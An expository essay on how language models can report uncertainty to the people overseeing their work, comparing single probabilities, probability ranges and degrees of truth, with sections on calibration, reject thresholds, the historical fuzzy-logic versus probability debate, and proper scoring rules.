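# How language models should report uncertainty to their overseers: probabilities, ranges of probability, or degrees of truth

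## What a confidence report is for, and three things a number can mean

A confidence report is a language model's indication of how much the person overseeing its work should rely on a claim. It may be a number, a range of numbers, or a verbal hedge such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". The overseer uses it to decide whether to accept the work, check it, or take over the decision. Passing a case from the model to a human or another checker is called deferral. Research on confidence reports draws on statistics, machine learning and the study of how people talk about doubt. It also involves an older dispute between advocates of fuzzy logic and advocates of Bayesian probability over whether probability can express every kind of uncertainty.

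Overseers need confidence reports because a model's wrong answers often look like its right ones. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined a question, as Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues recount in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). Readers had almost no way to tell from the responses which ones were right.

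### "Safe to merge: 0.7"

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and edits software with little supervision, changes the payment page of an online shop and reports to its overseer, "safe to merge: 0.7". The overseer can merge the change immediately, adding it to the shared code that the shop runs on, or ask an engineer to review it first. The right choice depends on what the 0.7 means, and it could mean at least three things.

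The 0.7 could be a single probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the agent believes the change won't cause an incident, such as an outage. The change either will or won't cause one. The agent doesn't know which, but would bet at 70% that it won't.

Or 0.7 could be the middle of a wide range, say 0.45 to 0.95. Perhaps the agent has met very little code like this shop's, and nothing it knows favours 0.6 over 0.8. The agent then has second-order uncertainty, meaning it is unsure both whether there will be an incident and which probability to give it. Theorists represent such a state with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the reasoner treats as admissible. Listeners may already partly interpret 0.7 this way. Ulmer and colleagues cite linguistic findings that people take multiples of five as approximate and a figure like 52 as exact, so "70%" tends to sound like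 "around 70%", though listeners can't tell from the round number how wide the range is.

Finally, the agent may know exactly what the change does. It has run every test, the payments go through, and the only defect is a misleading error message on a page that few customers see. The change is mostly safe, and 0.7 is a degree of truth. It measures how far the claim that the change is safe holds when all the facts are known, so more testing would not alter the number.

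A degree of truth makes sense here only because "safe" is vague. The word has no sharp boundary, so a change that makes the page a tenth of a second slower is a borderline case, and engineers who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether to call it safe. "Safe to merge" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the code won't crash, that an attacker can't exploit it, or that it won't conflict with another team's release, and a change can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. Ulmer and colleagues give the standard example "I saw the person with the telescope", which leaves open who has the telescope. The overseer can usually remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but vagueness remains, since "won't crash" still leaves open whether one harmless restart a month counts. Vagueness and ambiguity can each make a question indeterminate, so that more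 than one answer is reasonable.

### When to accept the work

Take the bet first, since it gives the simplest rule. Let accepting a bad change cost 20, in hours of engineers' time, and let a full review cost 2 and always catch the error. Write p for the probability that the change is safe. Accepting then costs (1 − p) × 20 on average, while a review costs 2 whatever the truth turns out to be. Accepting is cheaper when

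(1 − p) × 20 < 2, that is, when p > 0.9.

At 0.7, the average loss from accepting the change is 6, three times the loss from a review, so the overseer should send the change to the engineer.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this rule for machines that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), he showed that such a machine does best to reject a character, leaving it for other handling, whenever the probability that its best guess is right falls below a threshold that depends on the costs. Engineers still call this the reject option. In the merge example, the threshold is 1 − r/c, where r is the cost of a review and c is the cost of a wrong acceptance.

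The right response to the same report can therefore differ. If a bad change to an internal test page costs only 5, the threshold drops to 0.6 and the overseer should merge at 0.7. If a bad change to the payment system costs 200, the threshold is 0.99 and the overseer should have the change checked first. An agent that reports only "safe" or "not safe" has in effect picked a threshold itself, usually without knowing the costs. By reporting a number, it leaves that choice to the overseer. The threshold also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch only half, checking is less useful and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If they catch a third, it falls to 0.7, exactly the probability the agent reported.

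The other two readings are harder to use in this calculation. If the model reports a range from 0.45 to 0.95, the average cost of accepting could be anywhere from 11 down to 1, so it may be more or less than the 2 that a review costs. The rule requires a single p, so the overseer needs another principle to get from the range to a decision.

If the reported number is a degree of truth, the rule can lead an overseer to order an unnecessary review or skip a needed one. Suppose the misleading error message will certainly cost 1, and a 1% chance of an outage adds 0.2 on average. Accepting the change then costs 1.2, less than the 2 for a review, but an overseer who takes 0.7 for a probability will order the review anyway and waste a little time. Skipping a needed review costs more. An agent might give a change 0.95 because it meets nearly every standard of good code, even though one untested path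 carries a 15% chance of an outage. The overseer would accept the change because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.9, but accepting costs 3 on average and a review would have cost 2.

### Calibration and ranking

Even when everyone agrees that the number is a probability, it has to be a good one. Researchers check this in two ways, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses both.

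Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. If a calibrated agent gives a set of changes a 0.7 probability of causing no incident, about seven in ten of them will cause none. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, reports are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and each bin's gap is the difference between its average confidence and its share of right answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin. If 60 of 100 changes marked 0.7 cause no incident, and 85 of 100 marked 0.9, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05 and the error is 0.075.

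AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that the agent was more doubtful about a randomly chosen change that caused an incident than about a randomly chosen change that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

An agent can do well on calibration and badly on ranking, or the reverse. Suppose 70% of an agent's changes are fine and it marks every change 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and the overseer can't tell which changes deserve the engineer's time. Another agent might mark all its good changes 0.99 and all its bad ones 0.98. It ranks them perfectly, but an overseer who merges everything above 0.9 will merge every bad change. Tao and colleagues found that good calibration did not reliably go with good ranking. Nor were more accurate models always better calibrated. GPT-4.1 answered well but was poorly calibrated, while the less accurate Qwen3-235B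 gave reliable estimates.

Which measure matters more depends on how the overseer works. An overseer who uses a fixed threshold, such as 0.9, needs good calibration, especially near that threshold. A team that has time to review only the ten most doubtful changes each week needs only the ranking, not the numbers themselves. A team with a long record of past reports can correct poor calibration by checking how often reports of 0.98 were wrong, but adjusting the numbers can't separate good changes from bad ones that got the same score.

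### Getting a report out of a model

The most direct way to get a confidence report is to ask for one. The overseer's instructions can tell the agent to end each answer with a number from 0 to 100, or to say in words how sure it is. Most of the 53 publications on stated uncertainty that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed rely on prompting and use only numbers. To score words, researchers usually have a second model convert hedges like "might" into numbers. Asking is also the only common method that can return any of the three things 0.7 might mean, because the overseer can request a probability, a range of probability or a degree of truth. But the replies can be inaccurate. Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% in the answers of five commercial models.

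A second way is to use the token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability before it picks one. Tao and colleagues score an answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores about 0.71. The method takes almost no extra computation where the developer makes the probabilities available, but it measures how predictable the wording was. If the agent gave similar probabilities to "safe to merge" and "fine to ship", the score drops even though the two answers agree.

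Sampling means asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. If seven runs out of ten return "safe", the report is 0.7. This needs no access to the model's internals, but ten runs take ten times as much computation as one. Sampling can't reveal an error that every run repeats, so an agent that always overlooks the same bug will return "safe" ten times out of ten. The count also combines the readings that the overseer most needs to distinguish. Three runs might return "unsafe" because the model is unsure of the facts, because it interpreted "safe" as "secure against attackers" in those runs, or because the change is a borderline case. The report would be 0.7 for any of these reasons.

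Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also estimate its confidence from them, but an overseer who uses a commercial model rarely has that access.

Tao and colleagues compared token probabilities, stated numbers and hedges on 80 models, using MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test that runs from physics to law. They left out sampling and internal activations. Hedges, as scored by a second model, did best on both calibration and ranking, but this result needs some care. A single prompt asked each model for both the number and the wording, so the study doesn't show what a model would have produced if asked for only one. Some of the smallest models ignored the instructions and gave muddled answers. The scoring model marked these as highly uncertain, and many were wrong, which inflated the ranking score of hedges. The models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.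 Other findings in the study are more relevant to coding agents. Larger models mostly gave better estimates, and models that reason at length before answering made over 20% fewer highly overconfident predictions. Estimates were better on reasoning subjects such as mathematics than on subjects like law and history that depend on recall.

### What developers ask of their models

Two large developers have published what they want their models to do about uncertainty. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude should admit doubt or ignorance when relevant and avoid conveying a belief "with more or less confidence than it actually has". Anthropic also counts it as a breach of honesty to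 give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone. The passage on calibration doesn't prescribe a form, so Claude could give a percentage, a range or a plain "I doubt it".

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more specific. Its rule of thumb, which is similar to Chow's, is that a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and should be more explicit as the stakes rise. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Whether this ranking favours honest hedging depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before, which a scoring rule would specify. OpenAI also told its models to use conversational language and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer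 asked for them. A coding agent that followed this text would report "0.7" only on request. Otherwise it would say something like "I think this is safe to merge", and the overseer would have to guess whether that meant a probability above or below 0.9.

The October text separates some kinds of doubt that a single number combines. OpenAI lists gaps in knowledge, outdated information, unclear requests, unpredictable futures and questions there is no way to settle. Some of its sample phrases also indicate the cause of the doubt, such as "If I understand what you mean" for an unclear request and "If my sources are correct" for doubtful evidence.

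The instruction about percentages is OpenAI's position as of October 2025, and the company has revised the *Model Spec* since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list minor clarifications in December 2025, alongside new rules for teenage users, and a larger update on August 18, 2026, which removed outdated guidance for older models and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes describe the *Model Spec* as an outline of "intended model behavior", so an overseer who wants to know how a particular agent reports uncertainty still has to compare its past reports with what happened.

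## The dispute between fuzzy logic and probability

The argument over whether a number like 0.7 should be a probability or a degree of truth began in 1965, when Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, proposed a mathematics of vague categories. In the 1980s the argument spread to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These rules contain many words like "usually" and "high", which the programs' builders had to turn into numbers.

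David Heckerman, who later helped to bring probability into AI, recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that when he joined Stanford's AI programme in the early 1980s, people told him that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty. They preferred schemes such as the certainty factors used in MYCIN, a program for medical diagnosis. A certainty factor is a measure of belief in a diagnosis minus a measure of disbelief. Saffiotti points out in *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty* that a factor of 0 can therefore mean either that there is no evidence or that there is equal evidence on both sides. Probability was also difficult to use in practice, because Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives, needs many starting probabilities that are often hard or impossible to obtain.

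### Degrees of membership

An ordinary set either contains an object or doesn't. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) lets an object belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. A membership function for "tall" might give 0 to a man of 1.60 metres, 0.5 to a man of 1.75 metres and 1 to a man of 1.90 metres. Measuring the second man to the millimetre would not change his degree of membership.

Fuzzy logic extends the idea from sets to statements. Write t(A) for the degree to which statement A is true. The standard rules for combining statements are:

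t(A and B) = min(t(A), t(B))

t(A or B) = max(t(A), t(B))

t(not A) = 1 − t(A)

If a code change is safe to degree 0.7 and well documented to degree 0.4, then it is safe and well documented to degree 0.4, safe or well documented to degree 0.7, and not safe to degree 0.3. These rules match ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1, but depart from it in between. "The change is safe and not safe" gets 0.3, although ordinary logic counts every contradiction as false. "The change is safe or not safe" gets only 0.7, which violates the law of excluded middle, under which every statement of that form is true. Fuzzy logicians accept both results because in a borderline case neither the word nor its opposite fits completely.

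These rules are truth-functional, which means that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. Probabilities are not truth-functional. In one toss of a fair coin, heads and tails each have probability 0.5. "Heads and heads" also has probability 0.5, but "heads and tails" has probability 0, even though each part has probability 0.5 in both cases. If two claims have probabilities a and b, we can conclude only that the probability of both is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least the larger of a + b − 1 and 0. The exact probability depends on how the claims are related.

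### "It is very likely that Mary is young"

Zadeh's main complaint about probability was that it lacked expressive power. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh (1985) gave the example "it is very likely that Mary is young". "Young" has no sharp boundary, and "very likely" doesn't specify a particular probability. He asked how a probabilist would represent the sentence's meaning, and how anyone could then work out the likelihood that Mary is not very young.

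Fuzzy logic can take the statement "It is very likely that Mary is young" and estimate the probability that she is not very young. It treats "young" as a fuzzy set of ages and "very likely" as a fuzzy set of probabilities. The probability that Mary is young is her average degree of youth, with each possible age weighted by its probability. Zadeh usually handled "very" by squaring the degree, so a woman who is young to degree 0.8 is very young to degree 0.64. If Mary's average degree of youth is 0.9, the average of the squared degrees lies between 0.81 and 0.9, so the probability that she is not very young lies between 0.10 and 0.19. "Very likely" also covers other probabilities near 0.9, so the complete answer is a fuzzy probability, roughly "unlikely". This answer depends on the squaring rule and on the curve chosen for "young".

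Peter Cheeseman replied at the same conference in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985). He blamed the difficulty on a narrow view of probability as the frequency of an event in repeated trials. On that view, it is hard to make sense of a probability that Mary, one woman with one age, is young. The problem disappears if a probability measures belief in a proposition in a particular context. Cheeseman argued that fuzzy methods merely filled the gap left by the frequency view, and that they represented things in the same way as the corresponding probabilistic methods.

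A probabilist can handle a vague word by modelling when people would use it. In *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory*, Zadeh recalls that Loginov suggested in 1966 that the degree to which someone is young can be interpreted as a conditional probability. Suppose 90% of speakers would call a woman of 25 young, 40% would call a woman of 35 young, and 5% would call a woman of 50 young. A listener who thinks these three ages equally likely hears a randomly chosen speaker call Mary young. By Bayes' theorem, the listener should now give the three ages probabilities of about 0.67, 0.30 and 0.04. This calculation uses the same kind of curve as Zadeh's but no new logic.

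Cheeseman added that where the two methods calculate differently, the probabilistic one assumes less. For example, if two claims have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0 to 0.4, and it is 0.2 if they are independent. Someone who applies the min rule and reports 0.4 has assumed that the first claim is never true without the second. This is a serious objection if the numbers measure belief, but it doesn't apply if they measure how tall or how young a person is.

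The statistician Dennis Lindley argued in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He challenged his opponents by claiming that probability could do anything their methods could do, and do it better. He supported this claim with worked examples, axioms, and an appeal to scoring rules, about which he had proved a theorem in 1982.

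When critics charged that one number is too crude, Lindley's standard answer was to "extend the conversation" by adding variables. Saffiotti illustrates this with three statements: that a probability is about 60%, that it is between 40% and 80%, and that it is exactly 60%. Critics complained that a Bayesian writes all three as 0.6, but the Bayesian can treat the probability itself as unknown. "About 60%" might become a 0.5 chance that the right figure is 0.6, with chances of 0.25 each for 0.5 and 0.7. The average is still 0.6, but new evidence will shift this belief more easily than it would shift a firm 0.6. A Bayesian can handle a vague word like "young" in the same way, by adding a variable for how people use it.

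Zadeh remained unconvinced. In *A Challenge to Bayesians*, he described someone who looks into a box and sees about twenty balls, most of them large and a few of them small. He asked how likely a ball picked blindly is to be medium-sized. He argued that probability theory can't answer because it has no mechanism for putting such perceptions into a computable form. A Bayesian could supply distributions for the number of balls, their sizes and the meaning of "most", and then calculate. Zadeh was right that probability theory doesn't supply these distributions, but fuzzy logic doesn't supply the membership function for "large" either. In both cases, a person has to decide what the words mean before calculating anything.

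### Elkan's theorem

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, attacked the logic itself in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1993), asserting that a standard version of fuzzy logic collapses into ordinary two-valued logic. The following year, the magazine IEEE Expert printed a revised version with a rejoinder and fifteen replies, one of them titled "Elkan Goes Wrong – Again". The whole heated exchange appears as Elkan, Berenji and colleagues' *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994).

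The argument concerns two ways of writing "if A then B":

not (A and not B)

B or (not A and not B)

The sentences "not (A and not B)" and "B or (not A and not B)" are equivalent in ordinary logic, since each is false only when A is true and B is false, but the fuzzy rules can give them different values. Suppose A is true to degree 0.4 and B to degree 0.5. In the first sentence, "A and not B" is min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4, so the whole is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. In the second, "not A and not B" is min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5, so the whole is max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. Oscar Garcia, who replied to Elkan, worked out that the two differ whenever t(B) is greater than t(A) but less than 1 − t(A), which covers a quarter of all possible pairs of values. The gap is widest, at 0.5, when A is 0 and B is 0.5.

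Elkan's theorem shows that ruling out such gaps also rules out intermediate degrees of truth. If the min, max and 1 − x rules hold, and these two forms must have the same degree whatever statements stand in for A and B, then for any two statements, either t(B) = t(A) or t(B) = 1 − t(A). If A is completely true, every other statement must therefore have degree 1 or 0.

The proof swaps and negates A and B to get eight versions of the equivalence. Each version rules out some pairs of truth values, leaving only those in which the two values are equal or add up to 1. The systems scientists George Klir and Bo Yuan objected that Elkan's statement of the theorem included only one of the eight. Alone, that version requires only that t(B) be no greater than t(A) or that the two add up to at least 1. Elkan answered that he had always meant the condition to cover every substitution, and the theorem holds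 on that reading.

The fuzzy logicians' main reply was that they had never accepted all the classical equivalences. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets wrote that no author in the field had seriously considered doing so. Zadeh identified the step in Elkan's argument that fails. In fuzzy logic, we can rewrite "not (A and not B)" as "not A or B", which is still 0.6. To reach the other form, we have to add "and (B or not B)". This is harmless in ordinary logic, where "B or not B" is always true by the law of excluded middle. But when B is 0.5, "B or not B" is also 0.5, and adding it lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.5. Elkan had in effect assumed the law of excluded middle, which does not hold in fuzzy logic.

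Elkan pointed out that dropping this law is not enough to avoid the collapse. Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians use, also drops it, and the theorem still holds if one requires only the equivalences of that logic. Enrique Ruspini, a researcher on approximate reasoning, replied that negation works differently in intuitionistic logic, and that Elkan had therefore shown only that fuzzy logic is neither classical nor intuitionistic.

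The fuzzy logicians were right about this, and later mathematicians treated the theorem as a small result. A reviewer of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) called the theorem an "almost obvious fact", and *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) clarified its meaning with simpler proofs. But Elkan had a practical point, because engineers often rewrite rules to make them shorter or faster, and in a fuzzy system a rewrite that looks harmless can change the output. B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought the fuzzy logicians' position was formally reasonable but would be hard to work with in practice.

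Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel offered a simpler objection. Suppose John Doe's plane has crashed in a remote place and nobody knows whether he survived. If a fuzzy logician gives "John Doe is alive" a degree of truth of 0.5, then "John Doe is dead" also gets 0.5, and so does "John Doe is both dead and alive", which everyone knows to be false. The objection is correct if 0.5 expresses ignorance about whether he is alive or dead, but John Doe isn't a borderline case of being alive.

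Dubois, Prade and Smets based their reply on this distinction between degrees of truth, which suit gradual statements such as "John is tall", and degrees of uncertainty, which suit statements that are either true or false. In a 1994 paper, *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, Dubois and Prade showed that degrees of truth can be truth-functional for gradual statements, but degrees of uncertainty can't be truth-functional for all connectives. Elkan doubted that the two are always distinct. He suggested that the degree to which a person of 1.80 metres is tall might be the probability that people would call that person tall, which is close to the interpretation Loginov gave in 1966.

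### Why fuzzy controllers worked

By this time, fuzzy logic was already used in consumer products. Matsushita used it to steady the picture in a camcorder, and Honda used it in the automatic transmission of the 1994 Accord, although the company's brochures called it "grade logic". The "paradox" in Elkan's title was that a method with such disputed foundations worked so well.

A simple fuzzy controller for a fan might have two rules: if the room is warm, run at 40% of full speed, and if it is hot, run at 90%. At 27 degrees, the room might be warm to degree 0.6 and hot to degree 0.4. The controller averages the two speeds using these degrees of truth as weights, which gives 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60%. As the room gets hotter, the weights change gradually, so the fan speeds up smoothly. An encyclopedia entry, *Fuzzy Logic*, attributes the popularity of fuzzy controllers to this smoothness and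 to the fact that people can easily read the rules and improve them by trial and error.

Elkan found that a typical controller had fewer than 100 rules and often fewer than 20. The rules went straight from sensor readings to settings, so no rule used another's conclusion, and the gaps his theorem describes could not build up. Engineers or learning algorithms also adjusted the numbers until the device behaved well. Elkan concluded that almost any system of numerical rules would have succeeded under these conditions. Hamid Berenji, who worked on fuzzy control at NASA's Ames Research Center, objected that fuzzy sets made the small number of rules possible, because each rule covers a wide range of readings and blends into the next. He also pointed to more complex controllers, including one for a helicopter, in which the results of one level of rules feed the next.

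Elkan accepted that blending was an advantage but doubted that it would carry over to large problems. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If every input has five categories and each combination needs a rule, two inputs need 25 rules and six need 15,625.

Some of fuzzy logic's leading supporters agreed that the controllers' success was little evidence for the logic. Zadeh wrote that fuzzy logic in the narrow sense, a logic with many truth values, plays only a very minor role in control. E. H. Mamdani, who had built some of the first fuzzy controllers in the 1970s, compared them to digital circuits, whose success doesn't prove that George Boole correctly described human thought. Chandrasekaran applied the same caution to rival methods. He recalled that when two researchers replaced MYCIN's certainty factors with much coarser ones, the program solved the same cases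 just as well. Its medical knowledge was so thorough that the method of handling uncertainty hardly mattered.

Expert systems were a harder test because they draw long chains of conclusions. Elkan searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no expert system in use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Dubois, Prade and Smets replied by naming five. Elkan looked them up and found that the most impressive, a medical program called Cadiag-2, was still in clinical trials, and that the publications on the others described prototypes, tools or work in progress.

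Elkan's own example of how fuzzy reasoning fails was less convincing. He defined a watermelon as something red inside and green outside, and imagined a melon with evidence of strength 0.5 that it was red inside and 0.8 that it was green outside. The min rule gives 0.5 for "watermelon", but Elkan thought the two clues should reinforce each other and produce a higher number. Dubois, Prade and Smets pointed out that the number couldn't be higher under probability theory either, because the probability that a melon has both features can't exceed the probability of the less likely one.

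### Belief functions as a third party

Lindley had challenged not only fuzzy logic but also belief functions, a method that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed for cases where evidence is incomplete. Suppose a colleague says that a code change has passed its tests, and there is a 0.6 chance that the colleague is reliable. If the colleague is unreliable, the statement is no evidence either way. A belief function gives 0.6 to "it passed" and 0 to "it failed", and leaves the other 0.4 uncommitted. A Bayesian must divide that 0.4 between the two possibilities, using a prior opinion about how often changes pass.

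People who used belief functions therefore agreed with the Bayesians about what was uncertain, since the change either passed or it didn't. They agreed with Zadeh that a single probability leaves something out, but they wanted a way to show how much evidence there was. Wise and Henrion's 1985 paper, *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, had already separated the three methods by subject: probability for degrees of belief, fuzzy sets for vagueness, and belief functions for how far evidence supports or undermines a claim.

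Dubois and Prade worked on both sides of that division. Their 1988 paper, *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, was partly a reply to Cheeseman. It defended belief functions and possibility theory, which Zadeh had built on fuzzy sets. In possibility theory, someone who knows nothing about a claim can give both it and its negation a possibility of 1, whereas their probabilities would have to add up to 1. A fuzzy set can therefore describe ignorance too. If all we know about John is that he is tall, the degree to which a given height counts as tall is also the degree to which that height is possible for him. This double use of fuzzy sets helps explain why the parties so often misunderstood each other.

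### What was settled

It is now clear that min and max can't be the general rules for combining numbers that measure belief in claims that are simply true or false, as the coin and John Doe examples show. Dubois and Prade were as firm about this as any Bayesian. It is also clear that fuzzy logic collapses only if someone adds classical equivalences that it rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes a system whose axioms provably yield exactly the formulas that are always fully true. That result covers statements joined by words like "and" and "if". Jeff Pelletier, a philosopher at the University of Alberta, pointed out in 1994 that no such list of axioms can exist for a full fuzzy logic that also has "all" and "some".

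Much of the remaining disagreement came from people answering different questions. Cheeseman and Lindley asked how strongly to believe something, while Zadeh also asked what a sentence means when its words are vague. For instance, the payment-page change with the misleading error message could have a 0.99 probability of causing no outage and still be safe only to degree 0.7, without the two numbers conflicting. Zadeh came to this view and in 1995 published "Probability theory and fuzzy logic are complementary rather than competitive". In *A Challenge to Bayesians* he called for a coalition of methods that would include both.

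The dispute was only partly settled. By 2002, Zadeh was arguing in *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic* that probability theory should itself rest on fuzzy logic. Some probabilists still make the opposite claim, that probability can handle every case. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) adopts the working hypothesis that probability is an excellent "core language for AI" and treats why information is missing as secondary. This approach works for John Doe, but it works for a man of 1.75 metres only if calling him "tall" involves a further fact to be uncertain about, such as how many speakers would use the word. The two sides never agreed on whether it does.

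Fuzzy logicians also never settled how to tell whether a degree of truth is correct. In *An interview with Lotfi Zadeh, the father of fuzzy logic*, published in Dr. Dobb's, the Berkeley computer scientist William Kahan objects that fuzzy logic has no scientific content because it makes no claims that a test could refute. His objection is too broad, since anyone can test whether a fuzzy controller works, but it is hard to answer for a single degree of truth. If a forecaster keeps giving a probability of 0.7 to events that happen half the time, the record will show the error. No event could show that a man was tall to degree 0.6 rather than 0.5, although a survey of speakers might, if degrees of truth are facts about how people talk. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejected Elkan's paradox but still held that fuzzy logicians had to show why their method is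 the right one for vagueness and uncertainty. The researchers who have recently revived degrees of truth need to show this too.

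## The case for a single probability

Defenders of the single probability think a record of outcomes can show it to be wrong, a test Kahan found missing in fuzzy logic. The overseer can also use the number directly in a cost calculation, such as the one that gave a threshold of 0.9 for the payment page. Developers can use the record of outcomes to train models to give better probabilities.

### Why an honest report scores best

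Checking and training both require a way to score a report against an outcome. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. An agent that reports a probability of 0.7 that a change is fine scores 0.09 if it is and 0.49 if it causes an incident.

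Suppose the agent believes that the change has a 0.7 chance of being fine, and write r for the number it reports. Its expected penalty is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²

This is 0.21 if the agent reports 0.7, 0.25 if it exaggerates to 0.9, and 0.30 if it claims to be certain. Understating costs something too, since a report of 0.5 also gives 0.25. For any belief p, the expected penalty rearranges to

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

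The agent's report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when r = p. The agent therefore minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting what it believes.

A score with this property is strictly proper. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, define the term for any pair of penalties, one for when the claim is true and one for when it is false. Some natural-looking scores are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the unsquared difference, an agent with a belief of 0.7 that reported r would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. This falls as r rises, so the agent would do best to report 1.

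The Brier score also has a close connection with overseers' costs. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it by averaging a reward for answering or abstaining over all possible risk thresholds. In the merge example, accepting a good change saves the 2 that a review would have cost, while accepting a bad one costs 18 more than a review. These stakes are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.9, which is 1 − t to t for an overseer whose threshold t is 0.9. Now imagine many overseers with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, each of whom accepts the change if the report reaches their threshold. Write v for the outcome, 1 or 0. Their average gain is proportional to

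2rv − r² = v − (r − v)²

which is one point for a good change, minus the Brier score. An agent that doesn't know its overseer's costs therefore serves this whole group best by reporting its actual belief. Other spreads of thresholds lead to other strictly proper scores, provided that every part of the scale has some weight. A developer who knew that most overseers had thresholds near 0.9 could use a score that was most sensitive there.

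### De Finetti's dominance argument

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also used the squared penalty to argue that an agent's numbers should be probabilities in the first place. This means, for instance, that its numbers for "safe" and "not safe" should add up to 1.

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) illustrates de Finetti's argument with a forecaster who gives 0.6 to a claim A and 0.7 to not-A. Each forecast is penalized by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If A is true, the two penalties add up to 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65. If A is false, they add up to 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45. If the forecaster had reported 0.45 and 0.55 instead, the totals would have been 0.605 and 0.405. These are lower by 0.045 in both cases, so no opinion about A could justify the first pair of forecasts.

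De Finetti's geometric proof treats each pair of reports as a point in a square. The pairs that add up to 1 form a diagonal line, whose ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), represent the two possible outcomes. The total penalty is the squared distance from the forecaster's point to the end representing the actual outcome. From any point off the line, moving to the nearest point on the line reduces the distance to both ends. A point on the line can only move closer to one end by moving away from the other, so no other pair has a lower penalty in both outcomes.

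De Finetti had earlier made a similar argument about betting. Someone who considers 0.6 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and 0.7 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A is false, will spend 1.30 on two tickets that together always pay 1. De Finetti came to prefer the scoring argument because people who quote prices can bluff their opponents, whereas a forecaster who faces only a penalty has no opponent. In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, a bookmaker who thinks an event has a 0.5 chance, but expects the customer to put it at 0.75, does better to quote 0.70 than 0.5.

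Schervish and colleagues extend the argument from squared error to other strictly proper scores under mild conditions. If the score is continuous, then for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set scores better whatever happens. If the score has jumps, the better alternative may require picking the probabilities at random.

Language models make the mistake de Finetti described. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, sampled many answers to questions with only one right answer, then added up a model's average confidence in each distinct answer. On unfamiliar subjects the totals went above 1, even for a model they had trained to be calibrated. An overseer who asked such a model twice could get two incompatible answers, both with high confidence.

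But De Finetti's condition is only a minimum. An agent that assigned every change a probability of 0.99 for "safe" and 0.01 for "not safe" would meet it no matter how many of the changes failed.

### Lindley's theorem

De Finetti began with a particular score, but Dennis Lindley wanted a result that held for almost any score and any scale of numbers. In *Scoring Rules and the Inevitability of Probability* (1982), he proved that, under certain assumptions, there must be a fixed formula that turns scored reports into numbers that obey the laws of probability.

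Let f₁(x) be the penalty for reporting x when the claim is true and f₀(x) the penalty when it is false, and write f₁′ and f₀′ for their slopes. The formula is

P(x) = f₀′(x) / (f₀′(x) − f₁′(x))

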